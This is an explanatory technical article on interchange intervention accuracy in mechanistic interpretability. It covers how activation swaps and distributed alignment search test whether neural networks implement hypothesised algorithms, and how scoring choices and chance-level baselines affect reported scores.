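# Interchange intervention accuracy: chance levels, baselines and scores in untrained networks

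## Swapping activations to test whether a network follows an algorithm

Researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as evidence that a neural network follows a particular algorithm. The measure comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what trained networks do by the computations inside them. The researcher writes down the suspected algorithm, picks a part of the network that might hold one of its intermediate results, and copies that part's activations from one run of the network into another. If the network follows the algorithm, its output should change in the same way the algorithm's output would if that intermediate result were swapped. IIA is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

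Correct answers do not show which algorithm a network uses, so finding out requires looking inside it. A network that adds three numbers could add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first, and its sums would be the same. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) use this example to introduce the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They hypothesize that the network first computes x + y and then adds z. They write this as a causal model, called the high-level model, with input, intermediate and output variables, each with a rule that fixes its value from the variables before it. Because all the rules are known, researchers can work out what the model would output if any variable had a different value.

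In this example, the base input, whose run the researcher will edit, is (1, 2, 3), and the high-level model gives 6 for it. The source input, which supplies the replacement value, is (4, 5, 6), and its intermediate sum x + y is 9. Putting that 9 into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12, the counterfactual label for this pair. In the network, the researcher runs the source input and records the activations at the place hypothesized to hold x + y. They then run the base input, overwrite the activations at that place with the recorded ones, and let the remaining layers finish. This operation is an interchange intervention (many papers call it activation patching). If the network outputs 12, the result agrees with the hypothesis.

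One agreement is weak evidence, and this pair is a poor test. Each source number is its base counterpart plus three, so a network that stored y + z at the chosen place would also output 12, as 1 + 5 + 6. Using (7, 0, 6) as the source would distinguish the two possibilities, because the hypothesis requires an output of 10, while a network storing y + z would output 7. Researchers therefore test many pairs. In the strict theory, a single disagreement refutes the hypothesis. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats IIA as a graded version of that all-or-nothing relation, for networks that match an algorithm only approximately.

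### A network that fails neuron by neuron

The hard part is knowing which part of the network to swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network small enough to check by hand. The task is logical conjunction: two inputs, each true or false, and an output that is true only when both are. The high-level model copies the first input into a variable V₁ and the second into V₂, and outputs "V₁ and V₂". The network codes true as 1 and false as 0, and has two hidden units:

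$$H_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad H_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

$$O = H_1 + H_2 - 1.8$$

The network outputs "true" when O is above zero. Its hidden layer only rotates the input by 20 degrees. It classifies all four inputs correctly, though (1, 1) clears the threshold by only 0.08.

The obvious guess is that H₁ holds V₁ and H₂ holds V₂. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and we swap the first variable. In the high-level model, V₁ becomes true and V₂ is already true, so the counterfactual label is "true". The network does the following:

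| Run | H₁ | H₂ | O | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1), unedited | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source (1, 1), unedited | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Base, with H₁ taken from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Base, with the first rotated coordinate taken from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The swap in the third row fails. Changing the first input from 0 to 1 should raise H₁ by 0.94 and H₂ by 0.34, because the rotation spreads each input over both units. Swapping only H₁ leaves out the change to H₂, and the network's margin is too narrow to tolerate the missing 0.34. Of the sixteen possible pairs of base and source, this is the only one that fails for H₁, and one pair also fails for H₂. By the strict standard, these failures rule out the neuron-by-neuron match.

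The network does keep its two inputs apart, but along directions that are tilted relative to the neurons. Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates, Y₁ and Y₂, that exactly equal the first and second inputs. To swap Y₁, the researcher rotates the activations of both runs, copies Y₁ from the source run into the base run, rotates the result forward again and lets the network finish. All sixteen pairs now pass for either variable, as the last row of the table shows. Since the network has the same weights and gives the same answers in both tests, Geiger and colleagues call the first, negative verdict spurious because it came from an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

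### The alignment map and the search for it

The backward rotation is an example of an alignment map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines an alignment map as an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates, some of which can then stand for a high-level variable. The map has to be invertible so that the researcher can swap coordinates and then convert the result back into activations that the next layer can use. Invertibility also ensures that applying the map and inverting it without a swap leaves the network's output unchanged.

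The definition does not require a rotation, and *Parasite Features* (2026) likewise asks only for a learned bijective function, so curved, non-linear maps qualify too. Most work uses an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the activations without stretching them. In that case the swap has a compact form. Let the columns of a matrix A be perpendicular directions of unit length that together stand for one variable. Then

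$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + AA^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

so the base activations move toward the source activations along those directions and stay where they were along all others. In the conjunction network the direction for the first input is (0.94, 0.34), which is the pair of changes that the neuron-by-neuron swap had failed to deliver together.

The right angle is known in advance for that network, but not for a real one. Trying groups of neurons one after another soon becomes impractical. Geiger and colleagues estimate that checking every choice of 16 neurons out of 32 would take about 600 million seconds, or nineteen years. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), instead finds the matrix by gradient descent. Each training example consists of a base input, one or more source inputs, and the counterfactual label that the high-level model gives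 for them. DAS runs the network on all the inputs, applies the current matrix to the chosen layer, swaps the coordinates assigned to the variable, applies the inverse matrix, and runs the rest of the network. The loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the counterfactual label, which shrinks as the network assigns more probability to that label. DAS then uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the matrix.

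DAS trains only the matrix, which is part of the description of the network. The network's weights and the high-level model stay frozen. When researchers instead use the same kind of loss to change the weights, the procedure is called interchange intervention training, and its purpose is to make a network conform to a high-level model.

Gradient descent still leaves the researcher to choose which layer to search and how many coordinates to give each variable. The number of coordinates, called the intervention size, is one in the conjunction network. In the experiments of Geiger and colleagues, it ranges from 1 to 16 in layers of 16 or 32 units, and from 64 to 256 in a language model whose vectors have 768 coordinates. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) keeps it at one throughout, while *A Mechanistic Understanding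 of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS needs a manual search over it. A larger size lets the search use more of the layer. At the extreme, the swap overwrites the whole layer, and a simple layered network then just returns the answer for the source input.

### Hierarchical equality and MoNLI

Two tasks recur in experiments on IIA. The first, hierarchical equality, comes from research on relational reasoning in humans and animals. The network receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and must decide whether (w = x) = (y = z). The answer is "true" when both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. Each object is a vector of random numbers (four in the standard set-up). The network is a small feed-forward network with three layers.

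The natural high-level model has two intermediate variables, one for each equality. Suppose the base is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). Both inputs have the label "false", because in each one pair matches and the other does not. Replacing the base's value for the first equality with the source's changes it to "unequal". The second pair is already unequal, so the counterfactual label is "true". A network that repeated its answer for the base or the source would get this wrong.

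Geiger and colleagues test two other high-level models on the same network, and Sutter and colleagues reuse them. One stores only the left equality, w = x. The other stores only the identity of the first object and makes all comparisons in the last step. All three models solve the task perfectly, so telling them apart requires swaps rather than task accuracy. If the base stays the same and the source's first pair is (square, square), the swap should change nothing under either equality model, because the first pair matches in both inputs. Under the identity model, a square replaces the first triangle, so the first pair no longer matches and the output should flip to "true".

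The second task is natural language inference in English, which means deciding whether one sentence, if true, makes another true. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) built Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), a dataset for a narrow part of this task. They took sentences from an existing collection and replaced one noun with a more general or more specific one. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but not the reverse. Deleting "not" from both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. Every substitution yields two examples, one in each direction, so exactly half the labels are "entailment" and half are "neutral". MoNLI has 2,678 examples, 1,202 of them with negation.

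A short program can solve the task by checking whether the first word entails the second and reversing the answer if the sentences contain "not". The high-level model therefore has one true-or-false variable for the relation between the words and, in its fuller version, another for negation. For example, suppose the base pair contains "not" and changes "trees" to "elms". "Trees" does not entail "elms", but the negation reverses that, so the label is "entailment". If the source pair changes "pugs" to "dogs", the first word does entail the second. Combining the source's word relation with the base's negation gives the counterfactual label "neutral".

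### A search that maximises the score

Geiger and colleagues also used MoNLI when they introduced the interchange intervention, before anyone had a learned search. They trained BERT, a language model, further on the negated examples. They then chose the most promising of 36 places in the model and swapped whole vectors there for every pair of examples, about seven million swaps in all. The largest group they found in which every swap agreed with the program had 98 examples.

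Three years later, DAS reached an IIA of 100% on both MoNLI, again with BERT, and hierarchical equality. The two MoNLI results are not directly comparable, because the later study used a separately trained BERT and looked at a different place in it, and because the earlier study required every swap in a group to agree, which is much stricter than taking an average. Still, researchers could now claim much more than before, and the method spread. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found that DAS did best at locating causal variables in language models on *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses DAS to study how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts.

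The jump from 98 examples to a perfect score has two possible explanations. The structure may already have been there, rotated relative to the neurons as in the conjunction network, and DAS found the rotation. Or the search itself may account for some of the score. An orthogonal matrix for BERT's 768 coordinates has 294,528 free parameters (some only rotate a variable's coordinates among themselves, which leaves the swap unchanged), and Geiger and colleagues fitted theirs on at most 24,000 examples. They accurately describe this step as learning the alignment that maximises IIA, then present that alignment's IIA as the evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

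Optimising a score before reporting it is normal in machine learning and does not make the score worthless. Current papers differ on what a high score shows. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* takes it to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis, whereas *PLOT* (2026) takes it as support for the proposed match on the tested pairs, but not by itself as proof of an abstraction. Checking either interpretation requires comparing the optimised score with the score that the same search, given the same freedom, would reach in a network without the hypothesised variable.

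## How the score is computed and what papers report

The formula for IIA comes from the paper that introduced DAS. In slightly simplified notation, Geiger and colleagues define it for k high-level variables as

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\text{Inputs}|^{k+1}} \sum_{b,\,s_1,\dots,s_k} \Big[\, \tau\big(N_{\text{swap}}(b;\, s_1,\dots,s_k)\big) = H_{\text{swap}}\big(\tau(b);\, \tau(s_1),\dots,\tau(s_k)\big) \Big]$$

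Here b is the base input, s₁ to s_k are the source inputs (one for each variable), N_swap is the network's output after the swap, and H_swap is the counterfactual label. The function τ translates the network's inputs and outputs into the high-level model's terms, such as "true" and "false" in the conjunction network. The square bracket equals 1 if the two sides agree and 0 if they differ. The base and the k sources can each be any input, so dividing the number of agreements by |Inputs|^(k+1) gives the share of all combinations in which the two sides agree.

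With four possible inputs, swapping one variable gives 16 combinations and swapping two gives 64. All combinations count equally, including those in which the base and the source are the same input. An output that barely crosses the threshold counts as much as one that clears it by a wide margin.

No one can sum over every pair of English sentences, so researchers sample. They also differ in which pairs they keep, how they read the output and which run they report. A network small enough to recount by hand shows how much such choices matter. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an IIA of 81.25% for a second conjunction network, with these weights:

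$$H_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad H_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2, \qquad O = H_1 + H_2 - 1$$

As before, an output above zero means "true", and the network classifies all four inputs correctly. The hypothesis matches H₁ to the first input and H₂ to the second. The first score below is the published one, and the others follow from the same weights and hypothesis.

| What counts as a test | Successes | Score |
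|---|---|---|
| Every swap, one variable at a time | 26 of 32 | 81.25% |
| Only swaps that should change the answer | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Ordered pairs, with success required for both variables | 10 of 16 | 62.5% |
| Pairs of different inputs, with success required for both variables in both directions | 3 of 6 | 50% |

### Which pairs count

In 24 of the 32 swaps, the counterfactual label is the same as the base input's label, so the network passes whenever the swap doesn't change its answer. It passes 22 of these. In the other eight swaps the two labels differ, and the network fails half of them.

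In their 2021 experiments on BERT, Geiger and colleagues calculated success rates only on label-changing pairs, which they call "impactful", to isolate the causal effect of the swap. The task was a harder form of natural language inference, with three possible labels and sentences such as "every baker eats no bread".

The restriction removes the pairs that reveal unwanted side effects. In the conjunction network with the 20-degree rotation, the only pair that fails for H₂ has (1, 1) as its base and (0, 1) as its source. The answer should stay "true", but the network switches to "false". A score on label-changing pairs would be 100% because it excludes this pair. Reporting separate scores for the two groups of pairs avoids both problems.

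The DAS experiments balanced the sample so that the two labels were equally common. This stops a constant answer from scoring well, but it does not determine the proportion of label-changing pairs. When the hypothesis had two variables, Geiger and colleagues chose at random between swapping one variable and swapping both, each from a different source, so the score combines results from single and double swaps.

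Some researchers also drop inputs that the network gets wrong. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Interpretability at Scale*, which introduced Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that learns the intervention size. They applied it to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. Alpaca had to say "yes" if a price lay between two bounds and "no" otherwise, and it was right 85% of the time. A high-level model with one variable for each bound had a best IIA of 0.86 on all inputs, 0.88 on inputs Alpaca answered correctly, and 0.71 on a thousand it answered incorrectly.

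Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on the inputs it gets wrong and narrowly misses the right answer. But part of the 0.71 may come from swaps that have no effect. If Alpaca wrongly answers "no" to a base input and the swap should change the label from "yes" to "no", an ineffective swap counts as a success.

### Reading the output

There is little choice in how to define τ for a classifier with two outputs, but a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose that after a swap a model gives "the" a probability of 0.40, "yes" 0.35 and "no" 0.25, and that the counterfactual label is "yes". The swap counts as a success if the researcher compares only "yes" and "no", but as a failure if the researcher takes the most probable token in the whole vocabulary.

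*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* uses the narrow comparison, between "he", "she", "they" and their inflections, because words like "the" can be more probable than any pronoun. The Alpaca study evidently counts other words as errors, since an untrained model of the same design scores close to 0% on the yes-or-no task. The narrow comparison measures which candidate answer is most probable under the model, so it can count an answer as correct even if the model would never generate it. It also guarantees some successes by chance.

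The strictest option is to let the model generate text and require an exact match with the expected answer. There may be no simple alternative when answers are several tokens long. But then an unexpected space or a synonym counts as a failure of the hypothesis, even though it is not evidence about the variable. Wu and colleagues similarly note that a poor generation method or a rigid metric can lower task accuracy even where DAS finds structure.

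Changing the answer words helps show whether the swapped coordinates hold the variable or just the output word. When Wu and colleagues prompted Alpaca to answer "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", the matrix fitted on "yes" and "no" still reached 0.83. Scores fell in the last few layers at the final token, where Alpaca had apparently already merged the result of the comparison with the answer word.

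### One variable at a time, or all of them

The 2022 paper scores one high-level variable at a time and treats the others as part of the rest of the algorithm. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counts a pair as a success only if the network gives the predicted output for every variable in the high-level model. The small network scores 81.25% by the first rule and 62.5% by the second because no pair fails for both variables, so the second rule adds the two variables' failures together.

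If swaps succeed on 90% of pairs for each of two variables, the joint score lies between 80% and 90%. With five such variables, it could be as low as 50%. Joint scoring therefore tends to give lower scores to hypotheses with more variables, even if the network represents each variable equally well. Averaging, on the other hand, can hide a low score. If one variable scores 100% and another 60%, the average is 80%, although the network may not represent the second variable at all.

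### Fitted pairs, held-out pairs and the best run

The two main results tables in the DAS paper give IIA on training data, the same pairs on which gradient descent fitted the matrix. Geiger and colleagues also built test sets, with 19,200 examples for hierarchical equality and at most 1,920 for MoNLI.

Scoring on fitted rather than unseen pairs probably matters little for hierarchical equality. An orthogonal matrix for 32 units has 496 free parameters, and the training set had 640,000 examples, so the search could hardly have memorised the pairs. For MoNLI, free parameters far outnumbered examples, so scores on fitted and unseen pairs could differ substantially, and a perfect training score is much weaker evidence.

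Held-out pairs can differ from the fitted ones to varying degrees. A random split keeps the wording and format the same in both sets. Wu and colleagues used more distinct test pairs, fitting a matrix on the price range $5.49 to $8.49 and testing it on $2.51 to $5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. With irrelevant text in front of the instruction, the two-bound hypothesis still reached an IIA of 0.83, when Alpaca's task accuracy was 0.84.

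Both studies report the best of three runs. Wu and colleagues argue that this is the right number because the aim is to learn whether a good alignment exists, and gradient descent can get stuck and miss one. The same reasoning supports reporting the best layer. In a hierarchical equality network with 16 units per layer and an intervention size of 8, the two-equalities model reaches 1.00 in the first layer, 0.57 in the second and 0.50 in the third. The average of 0.69 would not be useful, since the hypothesis does not place the variables in every layer.

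Still, a maximum rises with the number of attempts even if they differ only by luck, and there can be many attempts. Wu and colleagues searched seven layers at each of several token positions. In the study of pronouns, researchers trained at every second layer and picked the layer with the highest IIA on the evaluation set, so they used the evaluation pairs to select the result as well as to score it. Sutter and colleagues give both the maximum and the mean, which lets readers see how reliably the search succeeds. If every run starts with a new matrix on the same trained network, as in the DAS experiments, neither figure is much evidence about other networks.

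### What an average hides

Very different patterns of failure can produce the same IIA. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, and every swap involving 51 of them fails, while all swaps among the other 949 succeed. IIA is then about 90%, and the hypothesis holds without exception on almost all inputs. If instead each swap fails independently with 10% probability, IIA is again about 90%, but the largest group in which every swap succeeds in both directions would contain only about 40 inputs.

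Geiger and colleagues reported the size of that largest group in 2021. They sampled 1,000 inputs that the network classified correctly and tested all one million ordered pairs. They treated each input as a point in a graph and joined two points if the swaps succeeded in both directions. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to one another, and the high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network on the inputs in a clique. The first MoNLI study used the same idea to identify its group of 98 examples.

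They also required at least one label-changing pair in the clique. Without that condition, the largest clique could be a group of inputs on which no swap should have any effect. Their trained BERT had sizeable cliques for almost every variable in the hypothesis, while a weaker network, which solved only 46% of the task, had much smaller ones. In the small conjunction network with an IIA of 81.25%, the largest clique contains two of the four inputs, (0, 0) and any one of the others.

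Clique size is a strict measure, because a single failed swap keeps two inputs out of the same clique, and finding the largest clique in a big graph is computationally hard. Li and colleagues relax the measure and use it to try to identify which inputs belong to the good region, rather than to report the region's size.

The procedure starts with inputs that the network answers correctly and fits an alignment by any standard method. It then builds an "interchangeability graph", which links two inputs if swaps in both directions succeed for every variable. The search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links and repeatedly adds the input that keeps the group most densely linked, as long as at least 98% of the group's possible links are present. The procedure removes the largest group as a "bucket", repeats the search if more buckets are wanted, and puts the remaining inputs in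 a last bucket. Finally, it trains a classifier to predict the bucket of an unseen input, which guards against groups that exist only by chance in the sample.

They first tried this on GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model, after training it on a logical formula of the form "(A and B) or C". DAS matched the formula's final output to a place midway through the network with an IIA of about 0.78. Despite this fairly high score, the buckets were evidence against the hypothesis that this place stores the output. One bucket contained inputs for which "A and B" is false, and the other contained inputs for which it is true. When "A and B" is false, the output equals C, so a place that stores only C looks as if it stored the output.

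If A, B and C are each true half the time and the chosen place holds only C, swapping it would produce the output the hypothesis predicts on 81% of pairs. The observed 0.78 is close to that, so most of the score could come from a different variable. Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the hypothesis as a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and recovered the full formula in two rounds.

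In the second test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, another small language model, was given ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who had filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model stores the position of the relevant statement and uses it to look up the name. Only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions, so the IIA was between 24% and 62%. The good bucket consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the hypothesis failed for the six in between.

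A classifier given only the statement's position selected inputs with an IIA of 90%, and 81% of the pairs of these inputs passed in both directions. Inputs selected by a classifier using features of the model's own activations scored 98% and 97% on these two measures. The overall score had combined a region where the hypothesis works well with one where it mostly fails.

In the third case, Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that holds the language spoken in a city, using a variant of DAS trained to leave the city's other attributes unchanged. Held-out IIA was only 14.3%, but the procedure found a bucket of English-speaking cities and a bucket of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of around 98%. These scores need more caution, because swapping the language between two cities in the same bucket should change nothing, so a swap with no effect would also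 score close to 100%. The 2021 rule that a clique must contain a label-changing pair would exclude single-language buckets.

Li and colleagues conclude that the coordinates do not represent language in general. High scores inside a bucket are expected, because the search keeps only groups in which 98% of pairs pass. The useful findings are how many inputs a bucket covers, what those inputs have in common, and whether label-changing swaps succeed within it.

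### Approximate abstraction and a score of 100%

In the formal theory, a high-level model is an exact abstraction of a network if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the high-level model. When this holds for only some interventions, Geiger and colleagues call the model an "α-on-average" approximate causal abstraction, where α is the IIA. Calling a model a 0.85-on-average abstraction of a network therefore means the same as reporting an IIA of 85%, and adds no further evidence.

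The average also depends on the mix of inputs. If every question to Gemma had concerned the first three statements or the last, the same hypothesis would have scored about 90%. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a higher IIA gives more justification for reasoning about the algorithm instead of the network. That holds on average over inputs like those in the sample, but for a particular input it depends on which inputs produce the failures, as the GPT-2 example shows.

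A score of 100% on every possible combination, including joint swaps of several variables, establishes exact abstraction under the chosen alignment map. The same score on a sample shows only that failures are rare among pairs drawn in the same way. Rounding can also hide failures, since a reported score of 1.00 on 640,000 pairs is compatible with up to 3,200 of them. The formula includes swaps of an input with itself, which change nothing, so a network that makes mistakes on the task cannot reach 100% on all pairs unless the high-level model predicts those mistakes too.

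A description can score perfectly without being the only correct one, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In the DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues matched coordinates in BERT's ninth layer to the relation between two words in MoNLI, with an IIA of 1.00. They then froze that alignment and searched within those coordinates for a smaller set holding the identity of a word, which reached 0.97 to 0.98. In the hierarchical equality network, the corresponding search for an object's identity within the coordinates for an equality never got above 0.51. Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT was storing the two words themselves in the matched coordinates, although every swap had behaved as if it stored the relation between them.

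## What the score is when nothing has been found

In the DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues could treat an IIA of 0.51 as a failure because a swap that carries no information about the variable scores about 0.50 on hierarchical equality. With a different high-level model or a different choice of pairs, such a swap can score 0.75 or 0.

A floor is the score of a procedure that uses no hypothesis about how the network stores the variable. Four floors need no learning:

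- **Untouched run:** leave the base run alone and score its ordinary answer.
- **Whole-layer swap:** replace the entire layer with the source's activations, so that a simple layered network gives the source's answer.
- **Constant answer:** always give the commonest counterfactual label.
- **Random subspace:** swap as many coordinates as the hypothesis uses, but along random directions.

If the network solves the task, the first three floors depend only on the high-level model and the choice of pairs, so researchers can calculate them before running any interventions. The untouched run passes when the counterfactual label equals the base's label, and the whole-layer swap passes when the counterfactual label equals the source's label. Only the random-subspace floor depends on the network's weights.

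### Equality and conjunction of two bits

Suppose each input is two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The base is (a, b) and the source is (a′, b′), so there are sixteen ordered pairs of base and source. The high-level model has one variable for each bit, and the test swaps the first, so the counterfactual label depends on a′ and b.

If the task is equality, the counterfactual label is "a′ = b". The untouched run outputs "a = b", which matches the label exactly when a = a′. The whole-layer swap outputs "a′ = b′", which matches the label exactly when b = b′. Each condition holds for half the pairs, and the counterfactual label is "true" for half of them, so all three floors are 50%.

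If the task is conjunction, the counterfactual label is "a′ and b". Three baselines each score 75% on this task, because each is wrong on a quarter of the pairs. The untouched run is wrong only when b = 1 and a differs from a′, the whole-layer swap only when a′ = 1 and b differs from b′, and a constant "false" only when a′ and b are both 1.

Keeping only label-changing pairs affects the floors for equality and conjunction differently. Equality has eight such pairs, those in which a differs from a′. Conjunction has only four, because b must also be 1.

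| Floor | Equality, all pairs | Equality, label-changing | Conjunction, all pairs | Conjunction, label-changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched run | 8 of 16 (50%) | 0 of 8 (0%) | 12 of 16 (75%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Whole-layer swap | 8 of 16 (50%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 12 of 16 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Constant answer | 8 of 16 (50%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 12 of 16 (75%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

On label-changing pairs, the untouched run scores zero by definition. The whole-layer swap stays at 75% for conjunction. Because b = 1 in these pairs, the counterfactual label is a′. When a′ is 0, the source's answer is "false" whatever b′ is, so the swap passes. When a′ is 1, the swap passes only if b′ is also 1. A hypothesis that uses most of a layer could therefore score 75% on these pairs without isolating anything.

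A stricter test keeps only pairs whose counterfactual label differs from both the base's label and the source's. This works well for equality, where four pairs remain. The untouched run and the whole-layer swap both score 0% on them, and a constant answer scores 50%. The test works poorly for conjunction, because the only such pair, base (0, 1) with source (1, 0), has the counterfactual label "true", so a constant "true" scores 100%. Adding two pairs whose counterfactual label is "false", base (1, 1) with source (0, 0) and the reverse, lowers the best constant answer to 67% but raises the untouched run and the whole-layer swap from 0% to 33% each.

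Balancing the counterfactual labels, as Geiger and colleagues did, only partly fixes the problem. If "true" and "false" carry equal weight in the conjunction task, the score for a constant answer drops to 50%. But the untouched run and the whole-layer swap each score 67%, because they pass half the "true" pairs and ten of the twelve "false" ones. The answer in Alpaca's price task is also a conjunction, with one condition for each bound, so balancing the answers would not by itself make 50% the right baseline there.

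Hierarchical equality and MoNLI both have the same form as the equality task, since MoNLI's label combines the word relation with negation in the same way. The published failures score close to the calculated value. In the third layer of the hierarchical equality network, the two-equalities model scored between 0.49 and 0.53. In BERT, the neuron-by-neuron match closest to the learned rotation scored between 0.47 and 0.51. The DAS paper also reports a brute-force search over groups of neurons as a baseline, but its nine figures for MoNLI are identical to the nine for hierarchical equality. This looks like a copying error, so the MoNLI row is best ignored.

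### Random directions

The conjunction network from the first section, whose hidden layer rotates the input by 20 degrees, is small enough that the fourth floor can be calculated exactly. The hypothesis assigns each variable one of two coordinates, so a random subspace is a single random direction. Swapping for the first input scores 79% on average over all directions, slightly higher than the other three floors. The average on label-changing pairs is 50%.

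Scores vary widely around the average. The worst directions, including the one that carries the second input instead of the first, score 62.5%. About one direction in twenty scores 100%. A researcher who tried a few dozen random directions in this network and reported the best would very probably report a perfect alignment. A random-subspace baseline should therefore use several draws and report their spread as well as their mean. If the learned result is the best of many runs or layers, the fair comparison is with the best of equally many random draws.

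In larger layers, the score for a random subspace depends on how many coordinates are swapped. A random subspace of k coordinates in a layer of d captures, on average, k/d of the squared distance between the base and source activations. Swapping one random direction out of 4,096 barely changes the activations, so the score will usually be close to that of the run with no intervention. Swapping 256 coordinates out of 768, the largest size in the BERT experiments, covers a third of the squared distance. Swapping all d coordinates swaps the whole layer. The score for a smaller subspace can fall outside the range between the no-intervention score and the whole-layer score, as the 79% in the conjunction network shows.

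### Many answers and open vocabularies

When a swap fails, the network usually still produces a sensible answer to the base or source input, rather than a guess drawn evenly from the possible answers. So with more than two possible answers, one over the number of answers is usually the wrong chance level.

Some variables fix the answer by themselves, such as a city's continent when the task is to name the continent. The counterfactual label is then the source's answer, so the whole-layer floor is 100%. The untouched run matches this label whenever the two cities share a continent. If a share pᵢ of the cities has answer i, the probability of a match is the sum of the pᵢ², which is at least one over the number of answers, with equality only when all answers are equally common. With made-up shares of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 4% and 1% for six continents, the untouched run scores 28% and always giving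 the most common answer scores 40%, while one over six is only 17%.

Pairs whose answer should stay the same after the swap can raise the baseline much further. Mueller and colleagues tested whether language models have a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition. The sums run from 0 to 198, so a uniform random guess would be right about 0.5% of the time. But the swap should change the answer in only three quarters of their pairs: all of the half chosen to require a change, and half of the rest, which are random. A model run without the swap therefore scores about 25%. Mueller and colleagues describe the results for the language model Gemma-2, which average between 29% and 33%, as at chance.

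The whole-layer floor may be higher still. In one example pair, the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71. Removing the carry from the base changes its answer from 92 to 82, which is also the source's correct answer. If all the pairs that call for a change are built this way, copying the source's answer passes half the test.

Reading the most probable token from an open vocabulary doesn't change this. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform random guess would succeed 0.002% of the time, and a swap that disrupts the computation might do about as badly, but a swap that does nothing still passes every pair whose label should stay the same. A large vocabulary does help on pairs whose label should change. With only two possible answers, any disturbance that flips the output passes such a pair, whereas with thousands it has to produce the right token.

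### The baselines that benchmarks print

Two benchmarks for locating variables in language models include a whole-vector baseline, which swaps the full activation vector at only one token position. This is a weaker intervention than replacing a whole layer, because the transformer can still use information from the base input at the other positions. A high whole-vector score can therefore be a real, though coarse, finding about which layer and token hold a variable.

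Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, asked whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, from its other attributes. They average the share of swaps that change the chosen attribute to the source's value and the share that leave a different attribute unchanged. Half the weight in the resulting IIA therefore goes to pairs whose label should not change.

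The whole-vector baseline scored 40.5% on entities held out from training and 39.5% on held-out prompt wordings. Running the model without any intervention would score higher, because Llama2-7B answers about 95% of the benchmark's questions correctly. It would therefore get about 95% on the second score and at least 48% overall. Any test pairs in which the two entities share the attribute would raise the overall score further.

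Several results look different when compared with the 48% that the untouched model scores. Principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variation, scored lower, at 39.5% and 39.1%. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activations as a larger set of rarely active features, scored about the same, at 48.6% and 46.8%. DAS scored 56.5% and 57.3%, which is 16 to 18 points above the printed baseline but less than ten above the untouched model. A version of DAS trained on both objectives reached 60.1% and 65.6%.

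The low whole-vector figure is also puzzling. Huang and colleagues report the best layer for each method, and a swap at the entity's last token should have little effect in the final layers, because later tokens have already received the relevant information. The best layer for the whole vector should therefore score about as well as an untouched run, but it scores lower.

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes the city part of RAVEL, addition and two multiple-choice tasks. One asks about the colour of an object named in the prompt, and the other, ARC, consists of school science questions. For both, the high-level model first computes the position of the right choice and then looks up its letter. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1 8B, with the mean over layers first and the best layer in brackets. The figures for the untouched run were calculated for this report from the mix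 of pairs they describe, assuming each kind of pair has equal weight.

| Variable | Untouched run (derived) | Whole vector | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions: answer letter | about 0 | 77 (100) | 94 (100) |
| Colour questions: answer position | about 33 | 46 (68) | 77 (91) |
| ARC: answer letter | about 0 | 68 (100) | 88 (99) |
| ARC: answer position | about 33 | 47 (72) | 74 (84) |
| Addition: carry | about 25 | 35 (45) | 54 (65) |
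| City: continent | 50 or more | 53 (62) | 75 (83) |
| City: country | 50 or more | 47 (53) | 58 (64) |
| City: language | 50 or more | 47 (57) | 63 (70) |

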